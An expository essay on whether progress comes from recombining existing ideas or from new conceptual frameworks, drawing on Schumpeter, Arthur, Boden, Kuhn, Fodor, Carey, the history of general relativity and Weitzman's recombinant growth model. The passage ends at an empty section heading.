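# Recombining existing ideas and creating new conceptual frameworks as sources of progress

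## What do invention, innovation and recombination mean?

Recombination means making something new by joining known elements. The standard example is Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable metal type with a screw press like those winemakers used. Much invention works this way, but a few advances don't clearly fit the description. Newton, and later the founders of quantum theory, changed the questions physicists asked and the terms they used, and it is hard to identify older ideas that they simply joined. Historians, economists and philosophers of science disagree about whether recombination and the creation of new frameworks are two sources of progress or one source at two scales. They have also tried to measure each kind, and some of the measurements suggest that major invention has slowed. The dispute matters in practice now that AI systems do part of the world's research, because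 a system that is good at joining known ideas may not be good at replacing them.

In everyday English, "invention" and "innovation" mean nearly the same thing, and "innovation" covers almost any improvement. Economists distinguish between the two, and they usually credit the distinction to Joseph Schumpeter.

### Schumpeter's distinction

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950) wanted to explain why capitalist economies keep changing from within. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter (1934) described all production as combining materials and forces. He defined economic development as "the carrying out of new combinations" and listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials, and a new organisation of an industry, such as the making or breaking of a monopoly. He added that the change must be a jump rather than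 a series of small steps, giving the example that adding mail coaches, however many, never produces a railway.

This scheme does not require inventors. An invention that nobody puts into practice is, in Schumpeter's words, "economically irrelevant", and the person who matters is the entrepreneur, who puts it into practice. *The Creative Response in Economic History* (Schumpeter 1947) gives two examples of ideas that went unused. Greek science had probably produced everything necessary for a steam engine, but neither the Greeks nor the Romans built one. Leibniz suggested a Suez canal, but the suggestion had no effect on economic history for two hundred years. Innovations could be modest, and Schumpeter counted the Deerfoot sausage as one.

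Invention is the first working out of a new device, method or idea, whether or not anyone uses it, and innovation is putting it to economic use. The inventor and the innovator are often different people. Sobel and Clemens (2022), in *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and the Profit-and-Loss System*, give the example of the upright electric vacuum cleaner. James Spangler, a department-store janitor, invented it in 1908, and William Hoover bought the patent and turned it into a business.

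### How the words changed

For most of its history, "innovation" was an insult. The historian Benoît Godin (2015) recounts in *Innovation* that Edward VI of England issued a proclamation in 1548 against people who "innovate" in church rites, threatening offenders with imprisonment. Monarchists later used the word against republicans, and neither the Protestant reformers nor the French revolutionaries used it to describe their own actions. It became respectable during the nineteenth century. After the Second World War, governments made innovation a policy aim, and the word's main sense narrowed to commercialized technology. Management textbooks still define it that way, as Blok (2021) points out in *What Is Innovation?*, although they tend to omit Schumpeter's insistence that innovation destroys old industries as it builds new ones.

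"Invention" has a different history. *Innovation* (Godin, 2008), a longer paper with the same main title, begins with Roman rhetoric, where *inventio* meant finding arguments. From the fourteenth century the word also covered finding knowledge, and from the sixteenth it was applied more and more to newly made things. Even then, novelty was judged locally, and rulers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries granted patents to people who brought in techniques that already existed abroad.

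Renaissance theorists of art classed combination as a form of imitation. They held that a painter who took the best features from several models was copying nature, and improving on it by the way the features went together. Later champions of original genius criticized such work as imitative and called it eclectic. Yet by the 1890s the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde was defining invention itself as a combination of earlier inventions, and in the 1930s the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan wrote much the same about technology. Critics still repeat some of the old criticism when they dismiss a result as "merely" a recombination.

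The distinction between invention and innovation is older than Schumpeter. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, finds a version in the 1790s, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham separated operations on the mind, which yield discoveries, from operations on matter, which put them into practice. Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, traces Schumpeter's notion of "new combinations" to Karl Marx and describes Schumpeter's theory as partly a new combination of earlier ideas.

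### A different question

Schumpeter mostly did not address whether invention consists of recombination. He wrote in *The Theory of Economic Development* that new possibilities are always present, "abundantly accumulated by all sorts of people", and that finding them is not part of the entrepreneur's function. Kurz describes this as a stream of inventions from which the entrepreneur picks the ones that will be profitable. Godin reports that the economist Vernon Ruttan complained in 1959 that Schumpeter had given no explicit attention to how innovation is generated.

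The debate about recombination and new frameworks is about that stream, so its distinction is separate from the one between invention and innovation. A recombination may reach the market or stay in a notebook, and so may an idea that owes little to anything before it. Planck's quantum hypothesis, for example, was a very new idea but not yet an innovation when he presented it in 1900. Schumpeter's phrase "new combination" can mislead here because he meant combinations of labour, land and materials, whereas recent writers mean combinations of ideas, components and techniques. In his sense, a firm that takes a familiar product into a new country has carried out a new combination, even if no one has had a new technical idea.

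### Three kinds of novelty

New ideas can be divided into three kinds according to where they come from. A new combination joins parts that were already known but had not been joined before. A new element is a component, effect or technique that was previously unknown, so nobody could have combined it with anything. A new conceptual framework changes the basic concepts that determine which questions, elements and answers a field recognises.

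Anthropologists between the wars anticipated parts of this scheme. H. S. Harrison, whom Godin quotes, held in 1930 that discovery supplies new knowledge of natural forces and materials, while an invention proper combines existing structures or devices. This is close to the distinction between elements and combinations, but it has no separate category for a change of concepts. In 1936 Ralph Linton divided inventions into basic ones, which open up new possibilities, and improving ones, which modify an existing device. His division is based on an invention's consequences, whereas the later term "macroinvention", meaning a radical invention without clear precedent, is based on its origin. Linton thought that basic inventions come at the end of a long series of improving ones, so a large effect is poor evidence that an idea had no precedent.

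Electric light gives examples of all three kinds. The lamp that Thomas Edison showed in 1879 was largely a combination of existing knowledge and techniques. Experimenters had known for decades that a current makes a thin conductor glow, and that the conductor burns up in air. Glassblowers could make the bulb, a mercury pump from the 1860s could remove the air from it, and Joseph Swan in England was building carbon lamps at about the same time. Edison's addition was to match the lamp to the wires that fed it. A high-resistance filament run at a higher voltage draws less current for the same power. The heat lost in the wires rises with the square of the current, so he could use thinner, cheaper copper wires. The plan of a central station with mains running under the street came from the gas companies.

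One example of a new element is an effect that Henry Round, an engineer working for Marconi, observed in 1907. He put about ten volts across a crystal of silicon carbide and saw it give off a yellowish light that was not caused by heat. Lamp makers had no such effect to work with before, and every light-emitting diode depends on it.

Round could report the glow, but no one could explain it with the physics of his day. Explaining it took a new framework. Physicists in Berlin had been measuring the light from hot bodies, partly because the lighting industry wanted a standard of brightness. To fit their results, Max Planck assumed in 1900 that energy comes in packets whose size depends on the frequency of the light. Over the next three decades this idea grew into quantum mechanics and then into a theory of solids. In that theory, the electrons in a crystal can hold energies only within certain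 bands, and an electron that drops across the gap between two bands may release the difference as light. The wavelength in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts, so red light at 650 nanometres needs a gap of 1.9 electronvolts and blue light at 450 needs 2.8. Physicists could now calculate which crystal would shine blue, and in the early 1990s researchers in Japan made bright blue diodes from compounds of gallium nitride. The white lamps now in most houses are another recombination, in which a blue diode is covered with a yellow phosphor, a kind of coating long used in fluorescent tubes.

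Some of these classifications are doubtful. Round combined a known crystal with a known battery, but the result was a new element. The battery itself is a similar case. In 1800 Alessandro Volta stacked discs of two ordinary metals with brine-soaked cloth between them and obtained the first steady current. Edison's filament is doubtful for a different reason, which is that its classification depends on how finely one divides the lamp into parts. It is a combination if the list of parts includes "thread", "carbon" and "oven", but a new component if the list starts from finished components. The claim that all novelty is combination gets much of its plausibility from the freedom to divide things very finely.

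Frameworks are hard to date as well as to classify. Planck took his method of counting energy packets from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases and at first regarded the packets as little more than a mathematical device. If physics gained a new framework, it did so sometime between 1900 and the late 1920s, through the work of a dozen people, and no single paper contains it. The three kinds are still worth distinguishing, even when a particular case is borderline, because they differ in what people could do next.

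### Patents, citations and productivity

Attempts to measure any of this rely on records that people kept for other purposes. A patent gives its owner the legal right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for publishing how it works. According to Godin, since the late eighteenth century an invention has had to be new, useful and originated by the applicant to qualify. Researchers were counting patents as a measure of technical progress by the 1910s, and many of them later concluded that the counts measure invention in Schumpeter's sense, not innovation. Theories and laws of nature are not patentable, so Planck's idea would not appear in such a count.

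A citation is a reference in one paper or patent to an earlier one. It shows what later workers used, or at least what they or a patent examiner thought relevant. A work that is cited often has presumably had some influence, but citations don't directly show whether that influence came from a combination, an element or a framework.

Total factor productivity is the part of an economy's output that the amounts of labour and capital in use do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours of work by 1.5 per cent. If capital earns a third of national income and labour the rest, their growth explains 1 percentage point each, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Since Robert Solow's 1957 paper, economists have often interpreted that remainder as technological change. New ideas affect it only once they are in use, so it reflects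 innovation rather than invention in Schumpeter's sense. It also includes the effects of better management, errors in the data and anything else the two inputs miss.

### Why the kinds need separate treatment

Each kind of novelty can run out in a different way. Sobel and Clemens illustrate Schumpeter's combinations with a cook who has 20 toppings and can make 1,140 different three-topping pizzas. That number is fixed, but it is large and most of the pizzas will be bad, so the cook may be limited mainly by the time it takes to taste them. One additional topping makes 190 more pizzas possible. How many more toppings the cook can find depends on what exists and how hard it is to search for, and the cook can't learn either from the first 1,140 pizzas. A new conceptual framework would change what counts as a topping, and nobody has a formula for how often that can happen.

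The three kinds contribute to one another, as Volta's battery and the blue diode both show, so a long slowdown in one might eventually slow the others. But the link is weak and slow to take effect. Engineers could go on finding profitable combinations for generations after physics had produced its last new framework, and the number of new combinations in patent records could rise while the supply of new elements shrank. A claim that one of the three has slowed therefore needs evidence about that kind specifically.

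## Is every new idea a combination of old ones?

The division into combinations, elements and frameworks would have little point if every new idea were a combination. Tarde and Gilfillan came close to claiming that every invention is one, and other writers developed the claim into theories. On their view, called here the combination thesis, all novelty comes from joining things that people already know, and great advances differ from small ones only in how many parts they join and how hard the parts were to join.

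### Four versions of the thesis

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré based his version of the idea on observing his own work. In 1908 he recalled trying for fifteen days to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that such functions do exist. Soon afterwards, as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he saw that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.

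Poincaré thought that a mathematician's skill lies in choosing among combinations of ideas, because anyone can combine ideas and almost all the results are useless. The best combinations, he thought, often join distant fields. He guessed that the unconscious mind forms great numbers of combinations and that a feeling for mathematical beauty lets only the promising ones reach consciousness. He admitted that this was a hypothesis. It relies on his memory of his own thoughts, and it doesn't explain the feeling for beauty, on which the selection depends.

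The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas looked for evidence in discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They published a list of these in 1922, with 148 entries according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper. For example, Newton and Leibniz both devised the calculus, and Adams and Le Verrier both predicted the planet Neptune. If an invention needs only parts that the culture supplies, somebody will combine them once they are all present, and often several people will. Ogburn thought the steamboat was very likely to follow once the boat and the steam engine existed. The psychologist Floyd Allport put Ogburn's position more strongly in a review, *Social Change* (1924), saying that the existing culture makes inventions inevitable by supplying inventors' materials and concepts.

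The list is weaker evidence for combination than it looks. One entry credits four astronomers with discovering sunspots in 1611. They all had the newly invented telescope, but they didn't discover sunspots by combining it with another idea. Another entry is the geometry in which Euclid's parallel axiom fails, one of the best candidates for a new framework in mathematics. Lobachevsky, Bolyai and perhaps Gauss worked it out separately. Simultaneous discovery shows that people needed the same preconditions for what they found, whether or not they found it by combining old ideas. Some entries are not simultaneous (a theorem about the hexagon has the dates 1639, 1719–20 and 1820). Ogburn also gave no weight to inventions that happened only once, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something well known. That is sensible, but it means that a long list of single inventions could not have counted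 against him.

In *Technical Change and Capital Formation*, the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher (1955) treated invention as a "cumulative synthesis" in which many small insights bring together things that were originally independent. First, someone sees that an existing way of doing things is unsatisfactory. Chance or deliberate experiment then brings together what a solution needs, an act of insight supplies the solution, and long critical revision makes it work. Before Newcomen built his steam engine, Torricelli and Pascal had worked out the principles of air pressure, and Otto von Guericke had built a pump that produced a useful vacuum. Usher thought it naive to ask which contributor was the real inventor.

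Usher qualifies the thesis, because he holds that invention takes insight as well as old knowledge. Unlike an act of skill, which a trained person can perform at will, an act of insight depends on circumstances that nobody controls. Judges had tried to draw a similar line in patent law. An American ruling of 1850 required more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic in the trade would have, and in 1941 the Supreme Court asked for a "flash of creative genius". Usher distrusted talk of genius, but he did not explain how insight happens either, so Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, calls his account "frustratingly vague".

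W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, has the fullest theory of the four. He defines a technology as a means to a human purpose. Each technology consists of components that are themselves technologies, down to elementary parts. Each also exploits a phenomenon by way of a principle. The fall of air pressure with altitude is a phenomenon, and the idea of using it to measure altitude is a principle. Arthur counts an invention as radical if it uses a principle new to its purpose. The turbojet qualifies because it replaced the piston and propeller with a stream of gas. Watt's steam engine, though economically important, does not qualify because it added a separate condenser to Newcomen's engine but kept the same principle.

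An inventor who has a principle must then solve the problems it raises, and the problems those solutions raise, until existing means can deal with each one. Arthur writes that "to invent something is to find it in what previously exists," and his best example is the cyclotron. Ernest Lawrence wanted to speed up charged particles without using enormous voltages. He came across Rolf Wideröe's proposal to send them down a row of tubes, with a modest voltage timed to push them at each gap, but calculated that the row would be too long to be practical. Because a magnetic field makes charged particles travel in circles, Lawrence could use a magnet to send them repeatedly through the same two tubes, each bent into half a circle, and push them at every crossing. Any physics student of the time knew both the electric and the magnetic effect.

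### The triviality objection

Calling something a combination rules out nothing until one specifies the parts. Every English text is a combination of letters. Using 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible texts of a thousand characters, and these include, apart from punctuation, every English passage of that length that anyone will ever write. It is true that Shakespeare recombined letters, but that is equally true of someone writing gibberish.

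The philosopher Terry Dartnall presses this objection with better examples in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds* (2005). Dartnall grants that *Hamlet* consists of words and Verdi's *Requiem* of notes, but replies that this doesn't explain why they are original or why they move people. Dartnall also doubts that all creative work has parts. A potter who shapes a lump of clay is not assembling anything. Someone who draws a face does not retrieve the curve of a cheekbone from a store of curves, because the curve is a property of that cheekbone and did not exist before it.

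A natural way to make the thesis testable is to fix the list of elements in advance. A historian could list every component, effect and concept that a field had in a given year, then check whether the next invention consists of items on the list. The items should be ones that people in the field chose among, so a playwright's list would contain words, characters and plots, and a printer's would contain letters. The steamboat fits the thesis because its elements would all be on a list from 1780, but the yellow glow that Henry Round got from silicon carbide is a counterexample because it would not be on a list from 1906.

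Any list of the elements available for combination soon goes out of date, because new combinations become elements themselves. Arthur (2016), in *Combinatorial Evolution*, criticizes most studies of complex systems for assuming fixed elements, and recommends studying systems in which new elements form from earlier ones. His standard example is the triode. Lee de Forest added a third electrode to an existing vacuum tube, and in 1911 and 1912 several engineers combined the result with ordinary circuit parts to make an amplifier. Slightly different circuits produced an oscillator, which made modern radio transmitters possible, and a switch, which led to early computers. This growth is consistent with the view that every new idea combines old ones, since each new element was itself a combination of earlier elements.

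Penicillin is harder to explain as a combination, because it came from Alexander Fleming's observation that a mould kills bacteria, and no earlier technologies seem to add up to that. Arthur raises this case in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*. He answers that a working treatment required existing processes for isolating, purifying and producing the active substance, and that penicillin had its "parentage" in these. He admits that it is partly a matter of taste which processes count as parents. He also says that, strictly, existing technologies make new ones possible, and that it is speaking "more loosely" to say the new ones arise from combining them.

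In the strict version of the thesis, an invention is made up of earlier things. In the loose version, earlier things only made it possible. These are very different claims. An oven makes bread possible but is not an ingredient. Similarly, glass dishes and nutrient jelly made it possible to notice what the mould did, but nobody could have learned it by rearranging dishes and jelly. The loose version is true of every invention, but it means only that inventions have causes.

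### What nature adds

In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) describes technology as developing in two ways. People combine existing building blocks, and they occasionally use technologies to capture newly discovered phenomena, which gives them more building blocks. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur tries to reduce the second way to the first. Radar exploits the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, but engineers harnessed the reflection with existing transmitters, circuits and receivers, so he writes that "we are back at the same mechanism".

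Not every new idea can be reduced to a combination of old ones. Arthur himself observes in his book that people in a universe with different phenomena would have had different technologies. Engineers in a universe where radio waves pass straight through metal could own the same transmitters and receivers and connect them in the same way, but they would not have radar. Since the parts and their arrangement are the same in both universes, the difference comes from a fact about metal that someone had to discover.

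If the list is fixed beforehand, the thesis therefore doesn't cover new elements found in nature, though the apparatus that reveals them may be made entirely by combining old ones. Frameworks are a harder case, because nobody detects a set of concepts with an instrument.

### Ideas that were impossible before

The philosopher Margaret Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas that a "conceptual space" already allows. A conceptual space is a structured style of thought, such as a school of painting or an area of theoretical chemistry. Exploration can go on for a very long time, since even chess has an enormous number of possible moves. Transformational creativity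 changes the style itself, so that people can think things they could not have thought before.

Applying the test requires knowing when an idea was impossible. On Dartnall's reading, a conceptual space is everything a set of rules can generate from a set of elements, much as a grammar generates sentences. An idea is transformational, on this reading, if the old rules could not have generated it. Boden's favourite example is Friedrich Kekulé, who explained benzene in 1865 by closing a string of carbon atoms into a ring. She holds that the chemistry of the time excluded rings.

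Whether Kekulé's benzene ring transformed the space of chemical ideas or only explored it depends on how one writes the rules. He transformed the space if chemists had a rule that carbon atoms form open chains, but he was exploring it if their rule was only that each carbon atom makes four bonds, which a ring allows. In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins generalised the point by treating a change of rules as a search through a larger space of possible rules. It is also easy to overestimate what a framework forbids, as Dartnall seems to in suggesting that Newtonian physics made it unthinkable for light waves to bend. In 1801 Johann von Soldner used Newton's mechanics to calculate how far the Sun would deflect a ray of light, which he treated as a stream of particles, and his figure was about half the one Einstein reached in 1915.

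Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives historical cases that are harder to dismiss. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, roughly a model achievement together with shared commitments about what the world contains and which problems are worth solving. In a revolution they replace the paradigm, and basic terms change meaning. Followers of Ptolemy counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, and Copernicans reversed this. A defender of combination can reply that the new definition, "body that circles the Sun", combines words Ptolemy already had.

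That reply works less well for oxygen. Ogburn and Thomas credited its discovery to both Scheele and Priestley. Priestley believed the gas was ordinary air without phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. Antoine Lavoisier decided that the gas combines with burning things, and he rebuilt the theory of combustion around this idea. Someone can list "oxygen" as the one thing that Priestley and Scheele both found only after adopting Lavoisier's concepts.

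Kuhn called two such frameworks incommensurable, meaning that no common vocabulary can express both without loss. Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam objected that Kuhn himself explained the old theories quite well in modern English. Kuhn answered that people can learn a language they can't translate, as bilingual speakers do. That answer is fair, but it raises the question of how people learn a concept that their old vocabulary can't express.

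### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept that isn't a combination of concepts they already have. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he assumes that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it against examples. Suppose an experimenter shows people cards and tells them which ones are "flurg", a made-up word that means green or square. A person succeeds by guessing that a card is flurg if it is green or square. To make that guess, the person must already have the concepts of green, square and "or", which the new concept combines.

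Now suppose that the concept is simple, so it cannot be defined in other terms. The only correct hypothesis would then have to contain the concept itself, and a learner who can frame that hypothesis already has the concept. It follows that people can learn complex concepts by combining others, but cannot learn simple ones, which must be innate. Fodor also thought that most ordinary words have no adequate definition, which led him to conclude that concepts such as "carburettor" are innate. He allowed that experience may trigger a dormant concept, but he did not count triggering as learning.

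Most psychologists took the conclusion as a sign that one of the premises was wrong. Even if the conclusion is right, it supports the combination thesis less than one might expect. The stock of elements would include every simple concept humans can have, even those no one has used yet. Nobody could list them all in advance, so the triviality objection applies again.

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's first assumption. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she argues that people sometimes use a process she calls bootstrapping to build concepts they could not have stated as hypotheses beforehand. Her main example is counting. Infants can track up to three or four objects and roughly judge larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At about two, children learn to recite the number words like a nursery rhyme. They work out what "one" means, then "two" some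 months later, then "three". A child at the "two" stage who is asked for five buttons grabs a handful. Then, usually between the ages of three and four, the child notices that each step along the list means adding one object, and extends the pattern to the whole list. Until then, for a year or more, most of the words were placeholders that had an order but no meaning. Carey finds something similar in Kepler and Maxwell, who reasoned with analogies and mathematics whose physical meaning they had only partly worked out.

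Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the pattern in the first few number words does not determine the right concept. It fits our numbers and a system that starts over after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve, equally well. To settle on an endless series, a child seems to need the idea of "the next number" already. Carey replied that all learning from examples leaves odd alternatives open, and that people learn anyway.

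Part of the disagreement is about what it takes to have a concept. Everyone accepts that the two-year-old has the capacity to acquire exact numbers. Fodor would take the possibility of framing thoughts about seven to show that the concept was already there, whereas Carey requires that the child be able to use it. Her criterion suits history better, because what matters there is whether people could state and test a claim at a given date. But her example differs from a scientific revolution. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to a person from ideas that are new in history, and the number concept is new only to the child. The child gets the list of number words from adults, whereas a scientist who needs such placeholders has to find them elsewhere.

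### General relativity

Einstein found his in mathematics. The general theory of relativity, which he completed in November 1915, is the usual example of a new framework, and one can also make a good case that it was a combination. Most of the parts were available by 1912:

- Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski's reformulation of it in 1908 as the geometry of a single four-dimensional spacetime.
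- The equality of inertial mass (how strongly a body resists acceleration) and gravitational mass (how strongly gravity acts on it). Newton had checked it with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later to one part in a billion.
- The geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, and the calculus that Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed for it by 1900.
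- Newton's law of gravity in the form ∇²φ = 4πGρ, which relates the gravitational potential φ to the density of matter ρ.

The last item works as a template for Einstein's equation, Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ, where Rᵢₖ and R are measures of curvature and κ is a constant. Ten quantities gᵢₖ, which determine distances in spacetime, replace the single potential φ. The stress-energy tensor Tᵢₖ, which describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, replaces the density of matter. The left side becomes a measure of curvature, which contains second derivatives of gᵢₖ just as the old left side contains second derivatives of φ. Mathematicians and physicists had defined every term before Einstein began to look for the equation.

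First, this description doesn't explain why anyone would want to join these things. Zahavy (2026) retells the history in *LLMs can't jump*, a paper on what artificial intelligence can discover, and stresses how little was wrong with Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Physicists had known since Newton that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, but had treated this as a fact that needed no explanation. In 1907, while writing a review article, Einstein realized that acceleration mimics gravity, and he came to treat the equality as the central fact about gravity. This gave him no new parts to combine, but it changed his view of what needed explaining.

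The same parts can also be combined in more than one way. Between 1912 and 1914, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström built a theory of gravity that respected special relativity and, in its later version, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. The theory was consistent and reduced to Newton's law where it should. But it predicted, incorrectly, that the Sun does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit drifts in the direction opposite to the one observed. Poincaré would have said, rightly, that invention consists in choosing between such combinations, but then we have to explain the invention by what guided the choice.

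Einstein himself chose wrongly at first. In 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help with curvature. Grossmann identified Riemann's curvature tensor as the right object, and they derived from it an expression nearly identical to the one in the final theory. They discarded it because they thought it failed to give Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields. Zahavy traces the error to their assumption that space stays flat in such fields, as it does in Newton's physics. In 1913 they published a much clumsier set of equations, which Einstein spent two years trying to justify. An assumption left over from the old framework thus kept him from recognising the correct combination for almost three years after he had written down something very close to it.

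Lists of ingredients like the one above tend to hide this. Van der Leeuw (2019), in *Novelty, Invention, Change*, observes that once people have found a solution, they no longer separate what they joined to reach it, and the result looks like a logical consequence of its premises. A historian who starts from the finished theory will pick out Riemann and Eötvös from the physics of 1912 and leave out the planet Vulcan and the mechanical models of the ether, although a physicist at the time did not know which of these the theory would need.

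Einstein did not think he had derived his concepts from the facts. Paty (1999), in *Scientific Creation According to Poincare and Einstein*, finds that both men based their account of discovery on a "free choice" of theoretical concepts. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew the process as a jump from experience up to axioms, followed by deduction down to testable statements. Zahavy bases an argument about the limits of AI on this diagram. But "jump", like Usher's "insight", names the step without explaining it.

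### How far is the difference one of kind?

Whether general relativity was a combination of old ideas depends heavily on the baseline. Einstein's equation is a new arrangement of terms that were already in print at the start of 1912. It was not a combination of the physics and mathematics of 1850, because Riemann had not yet given his 1854 lecture and no one could have written down the equation's left-hand side. Choosing the later baseline therefore credits some of the conceptual novelty to Riemann, and a defender of combination must then show that his ideas combined still earlier ones. If this regress ends, it ends either in a stock of innate concepts like Fodor's or with someone acquiring a concept that they could not have defined before.

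Even once the baseline is fixed, joining ideas differs from changing them. Putting a steam engine in a boat changed neither idea, and physicists could accept the cyclotron without changing their minds about magnets. But to accept general relativity, they had to give up some of their beliefs and classify familiar cases differently. In Newton's physics, a falling apple accelerates because a force acts on it, and an apple on a table is at rest because two forces balance. In Einstein's, the falling apple is moving freely, and the table pushes the other apple off the path it would naturally follow. Someone who added Riemann's geometry to Newton's mechanics without giving anything up would hold two incompatible accounts of the same apple.

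Revision of this sort is a better mark of a new framework than the absence of old parts. It depends less on how finely one divides the parts, since dividing "force" and "free motion" into smaller pieces does not make the two accounts of the apple agree. But revision comes in degrees. Chemists had to revise at most one rule to accept Kekulé's ring, but a great many to accept Lavoisier's chemistry. There is also no sharp line between changing a concept and changing a belief, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in the 1950s. One can say that Einstein gave "gravity" a new meaning, or that he discovered that gravity, in the old meaning, is not a force, and no experiment would decide between the two descriptions. The cyclotron and general relativity differ in kind on either description, but many of the cases between them have no definite answer.

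## How can recombining ideas sustain economic growth?

Once someone has made a successful combination, other people can use it as a part in new ones, as radio engineers did with the triode. Recombination therefore produces more ideas to recombine, and economists have used this fact to explain how growth can go on for centuries. In their models, growth soon comes to depend on how many combinations are useful and how much it costs to find out which ones are, rather than on how many are possible.

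In most growth models since Paul Romer's work of around 1990, long-run growth comes from new ideas, and an equation called the knowledge production function relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and the stock of existing ideas. Tsur and Zemel (2006) point out in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* that theorists mostly got steady growth by restricting the form of that equation. The economist Martin Weitzman instead tried to derive the equation from how researchers combine ideas.

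### Weitzman's model

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares invention to crossing existing plant varieties at an agricultural research station to get better ones. Suppose an economy has A ideas and researchers combine them two at a time, which gives A(A − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Some share of these pairs works. Each success becomes a new idea that researchers can pair with all the others. In the next period, they need to try only the pairs they haven't tried before.

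Matt Clancy, in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs are viable. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas after rounding down. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and these yield about 61 more.

| Period | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New viable ideas |
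|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 2 | 210 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 3 | 320 | 28,000 | 280 |
| 4 | 600 | 130,000 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1.6 million | 16,000 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

The stock of ideas grows by about half in each of the first three periods but more than ninefold in period 5, because each new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock. When there are about 150 ideas, each new one creates about 150 untested pairs, which lead to between one and two further new ideas on average, compared with ten when there are 1,000.

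By the same arithmetic, with a success rate of 1 per cent, growth takes off only if an economy starts with just over 50 ideas or more. An economy that starts with 50 gets 12 new ideas in the first round and 6 or 7 in the second, because each new idea leads to fewer than one further idea on average. It runs out of untried pairs before it reaches about 90 ideas, and growth stops.

Recombination can produce a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion, which resembles the history of income per person over the past two thousand years. Clancy describes a 2019 paper in which Roger Koppl and colleagues use recombination to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people tinker at random with combinations of two, three or more objects and notice when something useful results. An industrial revolution then has to happen somewhere eventually, perhaps under any institutions. But many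 other theories also fit this pattern of growth, and this one doesn't explain why the revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain.

The explosion also stopped, or never fully arrived, because income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for about a century. Weitzman's explanation is that testing a combination costs money. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. The United States produced about $21 trillion in 2020, which would pay for 21 million tests if all of it went to testing. Testing the 1.6 million pairs of period 5 would cost less than a tenth of that output, but testing the 153 million pairs of period 6 would cost about seven times that output.

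Once an economy has more untried pairs of ideas than it can afford to test, having even more pairs doesn't increase the number of viable ideas it finds. If each test costs $1 million and one in a hundred succeeds, a viable idea costs $100 million. An economy that spends $1 trillion a year on research then gets 10,000 viable ideas a year, whether it has 153 million untried pairs or 153 billion.

Weitzman's own version is more general, because the chance of success depends on how much researchers spend on each combination. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, gives the number of new ideas as H × π(J/H), where H is the number of new combinations, J is total research spending and π is the probability of success. This probability is zero without spending and rises with spending per combination, but by less and less. As combinations multiply,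 H outgrows J and spending per combination falls towards zero. Near zero, π is almost a straight line with slope c, so π(J/H) is about c × J/H. Multiplying by H gives about c × J, so the number of new ideas becomes roughly proportional to research spending, regardless of the number of combinations.

Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth lies in "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Growth is steady under this limit because processing capacity grows with the economy. New ideas raise output, and if a constant share of output goes to research, research spending rises in proportion and pays for proportionally more new ideas. Clancy compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has a fixed number of offspring. Steady growth does not require a growing workforce. Long-run growth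 is also the same whether researchers combine ideas in pairs or in threes, provided the probability of success is the same.

Even an abundance of combinations does not guarantee growth. Weitzman took the share of output spent on research as given, whereas Tsur and Zemel let people choose how to divide output among research, consumption and ordinary investment. In their model, growth continues only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future. The economy must also start with enough capital for its level of knowledge. Otherwise research stops or never begins, however many combinations remain untried.

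Steady growth also requires the success rate not to fall. Ideas built from many earlier ideas may be harder to combine, or new tools may make good combinations easier to find. According to Clancy, Weitzman examined both possibilities and found that growth can stop in the first case and become infinite in the second. The model can't predict how long growth will last because it takes the success rate as given.

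### Jones's recipes

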